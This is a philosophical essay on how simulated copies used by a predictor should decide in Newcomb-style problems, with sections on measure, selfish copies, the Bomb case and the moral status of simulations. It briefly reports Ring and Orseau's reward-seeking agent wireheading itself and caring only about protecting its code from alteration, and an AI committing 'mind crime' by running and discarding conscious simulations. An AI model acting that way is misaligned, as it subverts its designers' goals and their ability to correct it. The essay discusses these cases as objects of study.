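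In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a well-known test of whether people care about anything beyond their own experiences. He imagined an experience machine, which stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you are actually floating in a tank. You choose the experiences in advance, and once inside, you don't know you are in the machine. Nozick thought we would have good reasons not to plug in. He said we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

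If he is right about most people, that helps eva in one way. Someone who wants to have written a novel won't get what she wants in the tank, however satisfied she feels. Someone choosing between the boxes usually wants actual money, and an accurate ghost starts out with the same desires as the person it models. Many ghosts may therefore care about the outside world, but they would do so because the people they are modelled on do, not because coherence requires it.

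Entering the tank gladly would be coherent. The experiences there are real experiences in a real brain, so even a person who wants only those experiences has preferences about part of reality. A ghost's situation is more like learning that you are already in the tank, with no body to return to, than like being invited in. Even if you would refuse the invitation, you might not know what you would want after learning that.

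In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied a similar problem in artificial agents. They described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent set its own inputs. An agent built to maximise a reward signal will use the box to give itself the highest signal, whatever is happening outside. Its designers would consider this a disaster, but the agent has maximised its own utility function. Ring and Orseau compared four kinds of agent, and only the knowledge-seeking one behaved entirely as they had hoped. The reward-seeking agent's only remaining practical interest in the world was protecting its own code, because the signals would stop if anyone altered or destroyed it.

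Bill Hibbard proposed a solution in 2012. His agent uses its observations to build a model of its environment, then calculates its utility from the environment as modelled. The agent can predict that a delusion box would improve its inputs without improving the world, so it has no reason to use one. Hibbard's agent and the reward-seeking agent both maximise expected utility, but they behave differently because their designers gave them different things to value. A designer who wants an agent to care about the world therefore has to design it to do so.

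A ghost of Hibbard's agent would model the room it seems to be in, including the simulated boxes and money. If it came to suspect that the room was a simulation, it would still have to work out whether the "money" it was designed to value was the money in the room or the money outside. eva's ghost, who is confident that she is real, faces the same question when she hears that she should care only about what is real.

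### Whether there is anything unreal to care about

The metaphysical reading is wrong if it means that nobody can have preferences about things that don't happen. If you take one box, you never take both, but you had to compare the two options to choose. A utility function that ranked only the actual outcome would have nothing to compare it with.

In a more careful version of the claim, every outcome you rank is a way reality could turn out. This lets you compare taking one box with taking two. It might also rule out caring about people who don't exist in any world you could bring about, or who would exist only in a computation that nobody runs.

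Some people say they do care about such things. Garrabrant illustrates this with an imaginary dialogue about the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. In the dialogue, scientists have simulated a grid in which creatures have evolved and built a civilisation, and one creature has worked out how to build a device that would wipe out everything. Then the scientists cancel the project. One speaker still hopes the creatures survive, even though nobody will ever run the rest of the simulation. *suffering of the nonexistent* argues that our moral sympathies should extend beyond what exists, but concedes that many people will find this absurd.

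The speaker in the dialogue is at least hoping for something definite. Whether the rule leads from a given starting grid to an empty one is a mathematical fact, like whether a distant digit of pi is odd, and a person can want it to be one way or the other. If experience requires a physical process, no creature will suffer if the civilisation ends, and the speaker's sympathy is misplaced. The speaker would then be mistaken about consciousness, but people with mistaken beliefs can still have coherent preferences.

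The practical argument doesn't count against this hope either. Nothing the speaker does will change what follows from the rule, so the preference never affects a choice and the speaker never gives up anything for it. Ghosts are more of a practical problem, because the predictor does run them, and what she does to them may depend on what they choose.

### Measure as a degree of caring

A more radical objection to eva is that there may be no fact about what is real, and so nothing for a utility function to refer to. This idea comes from people who think many possible worlds exist, perhaps including every mathematical structure. They need to give the worlds different weights, called measures, since otherwise they couldn't say anything was more likely than anything else. People who think a world's measure describes how real the world is sometimes call measure "reality fluid".

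Wei Dai, in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), lists four interpretations of these weights and a problem with each:

| Which worlds are real | What a world's weight means | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | How likely it is to be the real one | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real |
| All of them | How likely you are to be in it | Before you observe anything, you have no reason to favour any world, but the weights can't all be equal |
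| All, but not equally | How real it is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
| All of them | How much you care about it | This is arbitrary too, but perhaps your values are allowed to be |

Dai leans towards the interpretation in the bottom row because it tolerates arbitrariness best. That interpretation is possible because expected utility depends only on each world's value multiplied by its weight. If an act would do 40 units of good in a world with a weight of 0.2, that world contributes 8 to the total. The contribution is the same whether you think the world is only slightly real and care fully about what is in it, or think it is as real as any other and care little about it. Nobody could tell from your choices which you believed.

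A commenter under Benja's post about l-zombies gave another reason to doubt that reality fluid exists: people in a universe without it would have the same evidence for it as we do. The commenter thought that what the physical world "actually looks like" was probably a matter of preference, and applied this to counterfactual mugging. If you don't care what happens in cases where you don't exist, the versions of you on either side of the coin toss want different things and would have to bargain. If you do care, it isn't clear why it should matter which version exists.

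Garrabrant goes further and thinks that no world exists more than any other. He just cares more about simple ones. On a common measure of simplicity, a world's weight halves with every extra binary digit in the shortest program that describes it. Garrabrant says his view makes almost no difference to how he lives. He prepares for the sun to rise because he cares more about worlds with simple laws, in which it does. When the other speaker in his dialogue objects that this isn't the same as expecting the sun to rise, Garrabrant asks what the difference is.

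One drawback is that a person's importance would then depend on the physics of their world. If describing one world takes ten more binary digits than describing another, its people matter 1/1,024 as much, even if their lives feel the same. Dai suggested avoiding this by caring about everyone equally and saying that simple worlds have more copies. A random endless string of binary digits is 1,024 times as likely to begin with a given program as with a particular program ten digits longer. But this again bases the weights on a count of what exists, a count Garrabrant wanted to do without.

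Another commenter objected to Dai that if weights are only preferences, you might as well care only about worlds in which everything goes your way. You could then wish for $1,000 to appear in your bank account and ignore the worlds in which it didn't. The commenter added that they had tried wishing for things when younger, and it hadn't worked. The reply was that people don't care only about lucky worlds. Someone who became convinced that all worlds are real probably wouldn't put all their savings into lottery tickets. This fairly describes most people, but it doesn't explain what would be wrong with someone who did buy the tickets.

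For the same reason, *PSA*, a survey of this debate, finds it odd that probabilities, or existence itself, should depend entirely on what we want. One of its readers gave an example from quantum physics. An experimenter can rotate a particle through a chosen angle so that a measurement has two possible results with unequal chances. The angle seems to determine those chances, whatever the experimenter cares about.

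### Bets that depend on what you value

The case for mixing probability with value is stronger when the question is who you are. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi treats a probability as the odds at which you would be indifferent between two bets, and applies this to Sleeping Beauty. Each time she wakes, she can choose to receive a chocolate if the coin landed heads, or if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below *p*. Her probability of heads is the value of *p* at which she is indifferent between the bets.

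This depends on how she values repeated experiences. After tails she wakes twice, so she might eat two identical chocolates and forget both. If that is twice as good as eating one, she is indifferent when *p* is 1/3. If it is no better than eating one, she cares only about her chance of getting at least one chocolate. The bet on heads gives her a chance of 1/2. The random number gives her a chance of *p* after heads and 2*p* − *p*² after tails, which average 1/2 when *p* is about 0.382.

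To avoid this, Matolcsi tries making the prize a happy planet that appears far away, which has the same value however many times she wakes. But this doesn't work if the question is whether you are in a simulation, because the bet has to specify whether the planet appears inside the simulation or outside it. A bet on whether you are a ghost has the same problem. If the planet appears outside, a ghost that cares only about its own room has no reason to want it. You would have to know what the ghost valued before you could infer from its bets how likely it thought it was to be a ghost.

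There is still a fact about whether you are a ghost, since the computer is either running you or it isn't. Betting is one way to measure a belief, and you can have the belief even if betting measures it badly. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi goes further and denies that any objective reality fluid makes some versions of you more real than others. On this view, which versions to help is a personal value judgement. But Matolcsi also rejects Garrabrant's weighting by simplicity, partly because of its paradoxical consequences.

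### Caring about the real world anyway

One of eva's readers suggested dropping the idea of a privileged real world. Another asked what happens if you care about reality for its own sake, and argued that a utility function isn't open to dispute, so if you care about reality, that is up to you. The reply was that objective reality might be a confused idea, and therefore incoherent to care about. Someone who wants to carry out the will of God and then becomes an atheist likewise has to find new goals that fit their new beliefs about what exists.

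The comparison shows that a preference can refer to something that doesn't exist without violating any axiom. If there is no God, no act carries out God's will better than any other, so someone who wanted only to carry it out would be indifferent between all acts. That indifference is coherent, but it doesn't help them decide what to do. Most former believers can still decide, because they also cared about the kindness or honesty they thought God wanted. *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014) imagines people having to make a similar adjustment about reality. A bell rings, and a voice tells everyone on Earth that they live in a multiverse of mathematical structures without a measure, and that they had better deal with it.

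Nobody has heard the voice, and the arguments against reality fluid are much weaker than the evidence that would make most believers give up their faith. Even if those arguments succeeded, someone in front of the boxes could probably go on caring about most of the same things. When she says that she wants real money, she can mean money in the building where the predictor keeps her computer, which her bank will accept and her children can spend. That building doesn't have to be in a world that exists more than other mathematical structures do. Garrabrant could agree with her about where the money is, because he thinks the building and everyone in it are one piece of mathematics, and the simulated room is a smaller piece inside it.

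## Whether a predicted agent has reason to serve the real person

A ghost can coherently not care about the real person's money. Every causal argument for taking one box assumes that it does care.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a post by a mathematics student who arrived at the argument independently, makes this assumption explicit. An agent that knew it was a simulation would try to do the best for its real-world counterpart rather than its simulated self. The student isn't sure this is reasonable and admits it "may be a failure point of the theory". The post's only support for it is that anyone designing a utility-maximising agent would want to build it this way. That is probably true, but it doesn't apply to the people facing the boxes, because nobody designed them.

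Neal also makes the assumption explicit. In *Decision Theory but also Ghosts*, eva's ghost picks whatever most benefits the real person "since our preferences are the same". "The same" is ambiguous here. Two passengers who each want the last seat in a lifeboat have the same preference in one sense, but they want different outcomes. An accurate model of you will think "I want to be rich", as you do. Whether that is a desire for *you* to be rich depends on whom it means by "I".

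### eva's replies to the selfish ghost

eva imagines a reader who is selfish "in a way that excludes other versions of myself" and sees no reason to make sacrifices for a more real one. eva answers with questions. Did yesterday's version of you steal all your money and spend it on cocaine? If eva tosses a coin, hides the result, and offers "heads-you" and "tails-you" a tiny sum to betray each other, do they both accept? Neither of you knows the spin of a particular electron in your brain, so does your selfishness exclude the version of you with the other spin?

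These questions show that hardly anybody is selfish towards every other version of themselves. But a selfish person can explain why the examples differ from the ghost's case. You look after tomorrow's version of yourself because you expect to become that person. You refuse to betray tails-you because you might be tails-you, and however the coin landed, you are the only version and will live with the result. In the ghost's case, there are two of you in front of the boxes, and only the real one gets the money.

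eva then suggests that the selfish reader change their own values, so that all their versions maximise a shared utility, "perhaps weighted by realness or something". eva adds that you needn't worry about the others breaking the deal, because they run the same decision function and will be sincere if you are. A causal reasoner can't take much comfort from this. She may expect the others to keep the deal, but her breaking it wouldn't make them break it, so if she is selfish she still does better by breaking it.

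The suggestion makes more sense before the predictor examines you, when you have a selfish reason to want any simulation of you to care about you. If you can change your values in time, the simulation will inherit the change. But a ghost that doesn't care what happens to the real person has no similar reason to change its values.

### Neal's doubt that a ghost could be indifferent

Neal thinks it would be bizarre for a simulation not to sympathise with the real person, since their thoughts are nearly identical and the simulation is never sure that it isn't the real person. He also doubts that such indifference is coherent. It would require a concern for "me" that is separate from any concern for people who resemble me. But who I am changes from minute to minute, so this concern wouldn't extend to my future self. Decisions affect only the future, so an egoist who cared only about "me" in this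 sense would have no reason to do anything.

An egoist can reply that she cares about whoever continues her own life, however much that person changes. Whether the real person continues the simulated agent's life depends on what continuing a life requires. If it requires having the same living brain, the real person doesn't continue the simulated agent's life, and the agent can be selfish without contradicting itself.

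If memory and character are what matter, there is a better argument for Neal's conclusion than the one he gives. Suppose that before an operation a doctor gives you a drug that will erase your memory of the past ten minutes. You would still care, for selfish reasons, whether the operation succeeded. A simulation that the predictor switches off after ten minutes is in much the same position. The real person has all its memories except those of the last ten minutes, and is about to live through ten very similar minutes. But the argument gets weaker the longer the simulation runs, because after a simulated year the simulation would have a lot to lose that the real person never had.

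The argument for taking one box works even if the simulation cares only a little about the real person. Suppose you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, and as the simulation you would value a dollar for the real person at a fraction *k* of a dollar for yourself. Taking one box is better if *k* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, so *k* must be above one thousandth, which is less than most people care about their cousins.

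If *k* is exactly zero, you are as selfish as the simulation in Carlsmith's example, and you have no causal reason to take one box. Neal concludes that a follower of CDT then takes both boxes, while a follower of EDT still takes one. Neal's claim that CDT favours one box against a nearly perfect predictor therefore depends on what simulated people want and on whether they are conscious.

### Rewards for the ghost

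A ghost has something of its own to gain or lose if the predictor rewards or punishes it directly, as one of eva's readers suggested.

Suppose everyone in the problem knows that the predictor will reward her simulation for taking both boxes. Let *R* be what the reward would be worth in dollars if you received it in ordinary life, and let *w* be the weight you give to events inside the simulation, so that *w* = 1 means they count in full. You still want the real person to be rich, and you think you are equally likely to be the real person or the simulation.

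- If you are the simulation, taking one box earns the real person $1,000,000 but gives up a reward worth *wR*.
- If you are the real person, taking one box costs you $1,000.

The expected advantage of taking one box is therefore

½ × ($1,000,000 − *wR*) − ½ × $1,000 = ½ × ($999,000 − *wR*).

So you should take both boxes once *wR* is more than $999,000. If you give simulated rewards full weight (*w* = 1), the predictor has to offer the simulation a reward *R* worth about as much to it as the million is to the real person. At a weight of one hundredth, the reward has to be worth $99.9 million. Lowering your credence that you are the simulation from 1/2 to 1/4 reduces the threshold for *wR* only to $997,000.

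A completely selfish ghost is much easier to persuade. It doesn't care about the real person's million, but it will take one box if the predictor rewards it for doing so with something it values at more than $1,000, since that outweighs the $1,000 you would lose by taking one box if you turned out to be real. A predictor who wants people to take one box could therefore persuade selfish people by offering their ghosts a reward such as a simulated holiday.

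She would first have to convince them that she would deliver the reward. Once the simulation has chosen, she has learned what she wanted to know and gains nothing by rewarding it. The real person will probably never hear whether she did. The calculation therefore assumes that you have some reason to trust her, such as a general policy of keeping promises to the people she simulates.

### The "sim" button

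In *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, what the copies do affects nobody outside the simulation. A person called X sits at a computer and can press either "sim" or "not sim". If she presses "sim", the computer creates a thousand simulated copies of her. Each copy faces what seems to be the same choice, although the copies' computers don't run any simulations. The payoffs, in units of utility, are:

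| | Presses "sim" | Presses "not sim" |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.9 |
| Each copy | 0.2 | 0.1 |

X and the copies are all egoists, and because they are identical and can't tell their situations apart, they all do the same thing. You are at the computer and don't know whether you are X or a copy.

Pressing "sim" gets you 0.1 more whoever you are. But if you press it, you are one of 1,001 people who did, and only one of them is X. Your expected payoff is (1 + 1,000 × 0.2) ÷ 1,001, or about 0.2. If you press "not sim", the computer never makes any copies, so you must be X and get 0.9. A follower of CDT presses "sim", while a selfish follower of EDT presses "not sim" because doing so would be evidence that she is X.

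One commenter compared the EDT choice to erasing the evidence for global warming from everybody's mind. People would then expect a better future, but they wouldn't get one. The comparison seems right, because if X presses "not sim", she gets 0.9 instead of 1 and nobody is better off. A copy who cared only about X would have no reason to object to "sim" either, since nothing a copy does affects what X receives.

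The same commenter thought this held only if being the same person depends on physical continuity. If it depends on psychology, each copy has as good a claim as X to be the person who sat down at the computer. Pressing "sim" would then mean that most of the people she becomes get 0.2. So if memory and character are what matter, a simulation can have a selfish reason to care about the real person, but the real person also has a selfish reason to care about her simulations.

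Another commenter said the problem would be harder if the copies did better by pressing "not sim". Suppose a copy gets 0.1 for "sim" and 0.2 for "not sim". If you expect to press "sim", you are almost certainly a copy and should press "not sim". But if you expect to press "not sim", you must be X and should press "sim". For a causal reasoner who assigns her credence as a thirder would, the stable solution is to press "sim" with a probability of about one in a thousand. X then creates one copy on average, so you are equally likely to be X or a copy, and pressing "sim" gains you as much if you are X as it loses you if you are a copy.

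Some commenters denied that identical egoists could want different things. They thought a utility function should rank ways the world could go, without also specifying which person is "me". One of them tried to illustrate this with D, who wants to be king of the universe and is about to step into a copying machine. The commenter suggested that D first replace the goal "I am king" with "D is king", so that the copy would help D become king. The commenter then saw that D might step out of the machine as the copy and would be working to make somebody else king.

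A ghost with D's new goal would serve the real person willingly. A ghost that kept the old goal would have the complaint the commenter noticed, without being confused. The copying machine argument shows why someone might want their copies to be loyal, but not that a disloyal copy is irrational.

### Dr. Evil's selfish reason to surrender

In Elga's story, Dr. Evil has not made his duplicates loyal. He is in an impregnable base on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends misleading messages. The Force writes that it has put his duplicate, Dup, in a replica of the base, where Dup is reading the same letter. If, within ten minutes, Dup does what Dr. Evil would have to do to surrender, the Force will treat Dup well. Otherwise it will torture him.

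Elga concludes that Dr. Evil ought to surrender because he might be a duplicate, even though he doesn't care what happens to duplicates. The threat relies on each man caring about himself, not on Dup making a sacrifice for the real Dr. Evil. The Force therefore needs the same kind of selfishness that undermines the argument for taking one box. If Dr. Evil thinks he is equally likely to be either man, and torture would be worse for him than giving up his plans, he should surrender.

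Elga argues for the even split with a simpler case. While Al is asleep, researchers toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him however it lands. When Al wakes up, he should be 10 per cent confident of heads. Elga thinks he should remain 10 per cent confident if he learns that he is Al. He should also remain so if he learns that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al, *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Only one set of credences satisfies all of this:

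| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| He is Al | 5% | 45% |
| He is the duplicate | 5% | 45% |

He is therefore 50 per cent confident that he is Al.

The either-or claim is the controversial part. To defend it, Elga supposes that the researchers let only Al wake up if the coin landed heads, and only the duplicate if it landed tails. Whoever wakes remembers being Al. If he trusted that memory, he would be confident that the coin had landed heads, and Al could have foreseen that whoever woke would think this, however the coin landed. Elga concludes that waking up gives you no evidence about how the coin landed.

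That seems plausible, but it is hard to accept unless you already favour the even split. Someone who was 90 per cent sure he was Al before he learned the either-or fact should afterwards be 50 per cent confident of heads, because the coin had a low chance of landing heads and he thought it equally unlikely that he was the duplicate.

Weatherson doubts that a person who wakes up in this way can assign a precise probability to how the coin landed. He gives the example of Mack, who rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this, but she knows nothing about the horses. She then hears Mack celebrating and learns that the number on the die is also the number of the winning horse. She had good reason to give each number on the die a probability of one sixth, but now her ignorance about the horses also affects her view of the die. Similarly, Al has learned that the coin landed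 heads if and only if he is Al. If he has no idea how likely he is to be Al, he may no longer know how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

Weatherson would represent this ignorance by a range of probabilities. Treating the two men alike means assigning the same range to being Dr. Evil and to being Dup, such as 0.4 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.8, or even 0 to 1. If the range is 0.2 to 0.8, surrendering is the better choice at every probability in it only if torture is more than four times as bad for Dr. Evil as giving up his plans.

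In Newcomb's problem, the same range of 0.2 to 0.8 would make no difference, because a caring follower of CDT has reason to take one box whenever her credence that she is the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001. Weatherson's objection affects her only if her range extends almost to zero, in which case causal reasoning no longer gives her a clear answer.

Weatherson also argues that an even split causes problems when there are infinitely many duplicates. In his example, Morgan learns that she is one of an endless series of immortal duplicates, each with a serial number on her left leg that she can't see. Every fifty years, Dr. Evil wipes their memories and writes on their right legs how many times he has done so. If Morgan splits her credence evenly and learns her left number, she will be certain that her right number is larger, because all but finitely many numbers are. If she learns her right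 number instead, she will be certain that her left number is at least as large. Weatherson grants that this isn't strictly a contradiction, but thinks it is good evidence against Elga's principle. The problem is less serious for people facing a predictor that runs a finite number of simulations.

Elga worries that Dr. Evil could have prepared for the letter by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and each due to be tortured if it surrendered. Dr. Evil would then probably be one of these brains and should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains that it would torture for refusing, and Dr. Evil could respond with millions. Elga is uncomfortable with the fate of the Earth depending on a "brain race".

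The same race could happen over the boxes. Suppose a rival of the predictor runs a thousand more simulations of you, which have no effect on the opaque box, and rewards each one for taking both boxes. You know this, and you spread your credence evenly over all 1,002 versions of yourself. If you give the rewards full weight, each needs to be worth only a little over $999 to outweigh the real person's million. An agent that cared only about the real person could ignore the rival.

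### Choosing the bomb

In other cases, it is hard to believe that a predicted agent should be so devoted to the real person. William MacAskill describes one, called Bomb, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it.

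A long-dead predictor simulated you to see which of two boxes you would take. She put a bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion times. In a note, she told you that she had predicted you would take the right box, so the bomb is in the left.

Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100. A follower of FDT takes the box with the bomb, because if her procedure returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there. MacAskill finds this more implausible than anything CDT or EDT recommends. Defenders of FDT reply that a person who burns is like a gambler who has lost a bet despite odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour.

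MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, then seeing a bomb tells you that you are not the simulation, and you should pay the $100. You have reason to doubt that the bomb is real only if the simulation also saw a bomb and a note. In that case, if you are the simulation and you take the left box, the predictor will leave the real left box empty and the real person will save the $100.

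Even then, a causal reasoner who cares about the real person won't necessarily take the left box. Suppose burning to death is as bad for her as losing $1 billion. If she expects to pay the $100, both the simulation and the real person see a bomb, and she is equally likely to be either. Taking the left box would mean a 50 per cent chance of burning for the sake of $100, so she pays. She would take the left box only if she thought the chance that she was real was below about one in ten million.

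She can be that confident only if she already expects to take the left box. The real person would then see a bomb only when the predictor had made a mistake, so anyone who sees one is almost certainly the simulation. The remaining risk that the real person burns is equivalent to losing about a millionth of a billionth of a dollar, which is trivial compared with $100. Causal reasoning can therefore support either choice, depending on what she expects to do, whereas under FDT she should take the left box regardless.

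The simulation's own stake in the choice depends on when the predictor stops it. The predictor needs to know only which box the simulation takes, so she could switch it off before the bomb explodes. A simulation that cared about the real person could then save them $100 by taking the left box, with no further harm to itself. A completely selfish simulation would have nothing to gain or lose, so a selfish person who saw the bomb would choose as if she were real and pay the $100. But before looking in the boxes, even a selfish person would have wanted to commit to taking the left one, because if she was real this would almost certainly save her $100.

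Now suppose the predictor lets the simulation continue through the burning. Let *w* again be the weight you give to what happens inside it. For someone who expects to take the left box, taking it saves the real person $100, but the simulation's burning counts as a loss of *w* × $1,000,000,000. Taking the left box is the better choice only if that loss is less than $100, which requires *w* to be below one in ten million.

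You could give the burning so little weight because you hardly care about simulated pain, or because you are almost sure that the simulation doesn't feel any. But you would have to be very sure. If you thought there was even one chance in a million that it would feel the fire as you would, and you cared about its pain as much as your own, the expected cost would be $1,000, so you should pay the $100.

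eva brought up this case in the reply about unreal rewards. On eva's theory, agents choose the bomb even if they expect the predictor to simulate their painful death, because they think a small amount of money for their real selves has much greater measure. eva added, "I'm not sure how they get to that position." It would take a ratio of more than ten million to one, and the ghost would have to accept it while believing that she was about to burn.

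## The moral weight of predicted people

A predictor who runs a detailed model of you may have moral obligations to that model, regardless of what the model ought to want. According to eva, the only problem with ghosts having experiences is that "then maybe I have to care about how they feel".

Philosophers discuss the moral weight of predicted people as a question about moral status. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers uses the term to mean that a being matters in moral decisions for its own sake. On the standard view, people have moral status and cups don't, since your reasons not to smash a cup concern its owner. A being with full moral status matters as much as an ordinary human and in the same way, while a being with partial moral status matters to some extent.

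### What could make a ghost matter

The main candidates for what gives a being moral status are the capacity for experience, having desires, and being an agent who reasons.

Chalmers tests the importance of experience with a runaway trolley that will hit either one conscious human or five zombies. He would save the human, which suggests that zombies matter much less than conscious people. He is unsure about a choice between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies, but in practice he would kill the chicken. He thinks even a one in a thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies over one chicken. He also allows that intelligence and agency might give zombies some moral status without any experience.

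Many philosophers, including Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer, have thought that only beings who can suffer or enjoy things matter. Chalmers disagrees. He imagines "Vulcans" who consciously perceive, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or sorrow. They still have goals, such as advancing science. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to shorten a trip by an hour. If he is right, a predictor who left all pleasure and pain out of a conscious simulation would still have to consider the simulated being's interests.

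On some theories of desire, this conclusion would not follow, because wanting something involves feeling pleased at getting it. Chalmers replies that people often do mundane things that bring them no pleasure, and that neuroscientists attribute wanting and liking to different systems in the brain.

| Predicted agent | Capacity for experience | Desires | Reasons about what to do |
|---|---|---|---|
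| Group statistics | No | No | No |
| A friend's idea of you | Probably not | Probably only the friend's | Probably only the friend does |
| A detailed model that wrongly believes it has experiences | No | Yes, unless desires need feelings | Yes |
| A conscious simulation without pleasure or pain | Yes | Yes, unless desires need feelings | Yes |
| A conscious simulation of you | Yes | Yes | Yes |

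If only experience matters morally, a predictor can treat a ghost that falsely believes it has experiences however she likes, because a false belief that you are in pain doesn't hurt. But a ghost that believes it is burning will want the burning to stop, and if desires also matter, the predictor has a reason to stop it.

### If illusionism is true

Illusionists think everybody is wrong about their experiences in this way. In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer asks what would happen to moral status if illusionists were right. He assumes materialism, the view that minds consist entirely of ordinary physical processes, and argues that this leaves two main options.

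One view is that experiences only seem to feel like something, so how they feel can't give anybody moral status. The other view is that these feelings exist and are physical, but are quite different from how they seem when we attend to them. Kammerer thinks they would still be a poor basis for moral status. We are sure that pain is bad in itself mainly because its badness seems obvious when we feel it, and we have less reason to trust that impression if introspection misleads us about what pain is. There may also be no exact fact about which physical processes count as conscious, in which case consciousness can't support a sharp division between beings that matter and beings that don't.

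Kammerer thinks we can do ethics without appealing to sentience, but he warns against looking for some other property to divide all creatures into two classes. He doesn't conclude that we may treat animals however we like.

If the stronger kind of illusionism is true, you can't dismiss a ghost because it only believes it has experiences, since the same is true of you. Whatever makes it wrong to burn you, such as your desperate wish for it to stop, is also present in an accurate enough simulation of you. So illusionism removes one reason to care about ghosts, but also the main reason to care about them less than about people.

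One could object that our desires also seem important largely because of how they feel. If we can't trust that feeling, desires may be no better a basis for ethics than pain. Leonard Dung has defended the moral importance of sentience against Kammerer, who replied in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024).

### Mind crime

According to LessWrong, Nick Bostrom coined the term "mind crime" in *Superintelligence*. It means mistreating a computational process that has moral value. In the usual example, an advanced AI predicts how people will behave by running conscious simulations of them, puts the simulations through the situations it is testing, and then discards them.

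Yudkowsky described the problem in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), using the planets as a comparison. Astronomers could not work out that Neptune existed until they had models that followed the known planets from moment to moment. Likewise, the most accurate model of a person may have to follow their thoughts. An AI might try trillions of such models and discard each one when that model made a wrong prediction. If the models were people, Yudkowsky wrote, they would "die when they are disproven".

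Arbital's *Mindcrime* separates this problem from the question of whether you are in a simulation. It is wrong to mistreat a model of you if the model is a person, even if it doesn't have your experiences and can tell itself apart from you. For example, a predictor might use a model that chooses as you do but has a different childhood and a worse temper. You could rule out being that model by remembering your childhood, but it could still suffer.

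Leaving parts of a model vague may not avoid the problem. A predictor's model might record a 70 per cent chance that you will remember a certain lecture, without working through the memory itself. But Yudkowsky argues that the parts of a model labelled "abstract" are still parts of a working process, and the process as a whole may be conscious. A model could leave out much of a person and still compute the rest in enough detail to be a person.

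### A test for models that aren't people

Yudkowsky proposes a safeguard called a "nonperson predicate", a test that classifies any model as either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for any number of harmless models, as long as it never returns "definitely not a person" for a model that is a person.

Suppose a predictor has ten possible models of you. One of them is a person, but she doesn't know which. A test that errs only towards caution clears four and is inconclusive about the other six. She can use any of the four without harming anyone. She gives up five other harmless models, but she doesn't need to know which five they are. Such a test would be enough, because too much caution may make her forecasts worse, while too little may lead her to create somebody and then delete them.

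Such a test would also require less knowledge than a full theory of consciousness. You would only need to know one thing that every conscious process must have, because you could then rule out consciousness in any model that lacks it. Yudkowsky thinks solving half the problem would be enough in theory, but he suspects that in practice nobody can stop being confused about only half of it. He admits he has no useful test of this kind.

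It is easy to design a useless one, because a test that always said "don't know" would never clear a person. A useful test has to clear at least some models that predict people well, and this is difficult for several reasons:

- It can't clear a whole type of calculation if calculations of that type can imitate any computer. A simulation of gravity sounds harmless, but in a large enough one the moving bodies could form a computer, and that computer could run a person.
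- A predictor who searches for the most accurate model that passes may find one of the test's mistakes. Arbital expects the best remaining alternative to a forbidden model of a human to be unusually likely to be conscious.
- The test mustn't create the person it is looking for. One commenter pointed out that if you find out whether a model is a person by running it and asking how it feels, you have already run it.

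Another Arbital commenter was more optimistic, arguing that an AI with only a rough understanding of Yudkowsky's values could tell that he would object to being simulated for a thousand years, and could ask a human about less obvious cases. Yudkowsky replied that an AI might not be able to apply his views to computer programs without first simulating a lot of people.

The test also protects only people. One of Yudkowsky's readers thought personhood was a matter of degree, and cared less about a dog than a human and less about a fly than a dog. A model could have no more of a mind than a dog and still feel pain. The test could correctly classify it as not a person, and the predictor might then hurt it.

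### Whether two identical runs count twice

A computer that performs every operation twice might contain two conscious beings or only one. Neal wondered whether the difference matters, and it matters a good deal if the beings are in pain.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) imagines someone deciding whether to copy a brain that is in severe pain. On the view he calls Duplication, there would then be two painful experiences. On the view he calls Unification, there would still be only one, so making the copy would add no pain.

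Bostrom finds Unification hard to believe, especially if the universe is infinite. Every possible state of a human brain would then almost certainly occur somewhere, whatever we do. Under Unification, we could never cause any pain, because the same pain would already exist elsewhere. He rejects this conclusion and therefore accepts Duplication. In a mailing-list message, Bruno (2008) called this reasoning "wishful thinking" and argued that ethics could survive because some experiences would still be rarer than others.

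Bostrom also has an argument about evidence rather than ethics. Suppose the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin. In a universe where every possible observation occurs, a few people will measure 3.1 kelvin by mistake, but far more will measure 2.7, so your own reading is evidence of the true temperature. Under Unification, each exact experience occurs only once, however many people seem to have it, so the correct readings would no longer outnumber the mistaken ones.

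Bostrom's account of how one experience becomes two largely answers Neal's question. Suppose every component of a computer has a twin. If the signals from each pair merge before the next step, neither half of the machine can carry on a calculation by itself. Only single operations happen twice, and these are much too simple to be experiences, so there is one conscious being. If the two halves run separately for long enough to go through a stretch of thought, there are two. So on Bostrom's account, a computer contains one deliberating person if it compares its results after every operation, and two if it runs the whole deliberation twice and compares only the final choices.

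A predictor who runs many simulations will vary them, but they might still start out identical. Suppose 1,000 simulations run identically for six minutes and then think different thoughts for four more. Under Duplication, this is about 167 hours of experience. Under Unification, the six minutes count only once, and the total is about 67 hours.

Bostrom also thinks there can be a fraction of an experience. A computer with unreliable parts might, by luck, go through exactly the same steps as a reliable one. If the parts were completely random, it wouldn't be running the program, and it seems arbitrary to pick a degree of unreliability at which the experience vanishes. He concludes that the amount of experience can fall gradually while its character stays the same. There could be 0.3 of a pain, which would be less than one pain in the same sense that one person's pain is less than two people's.

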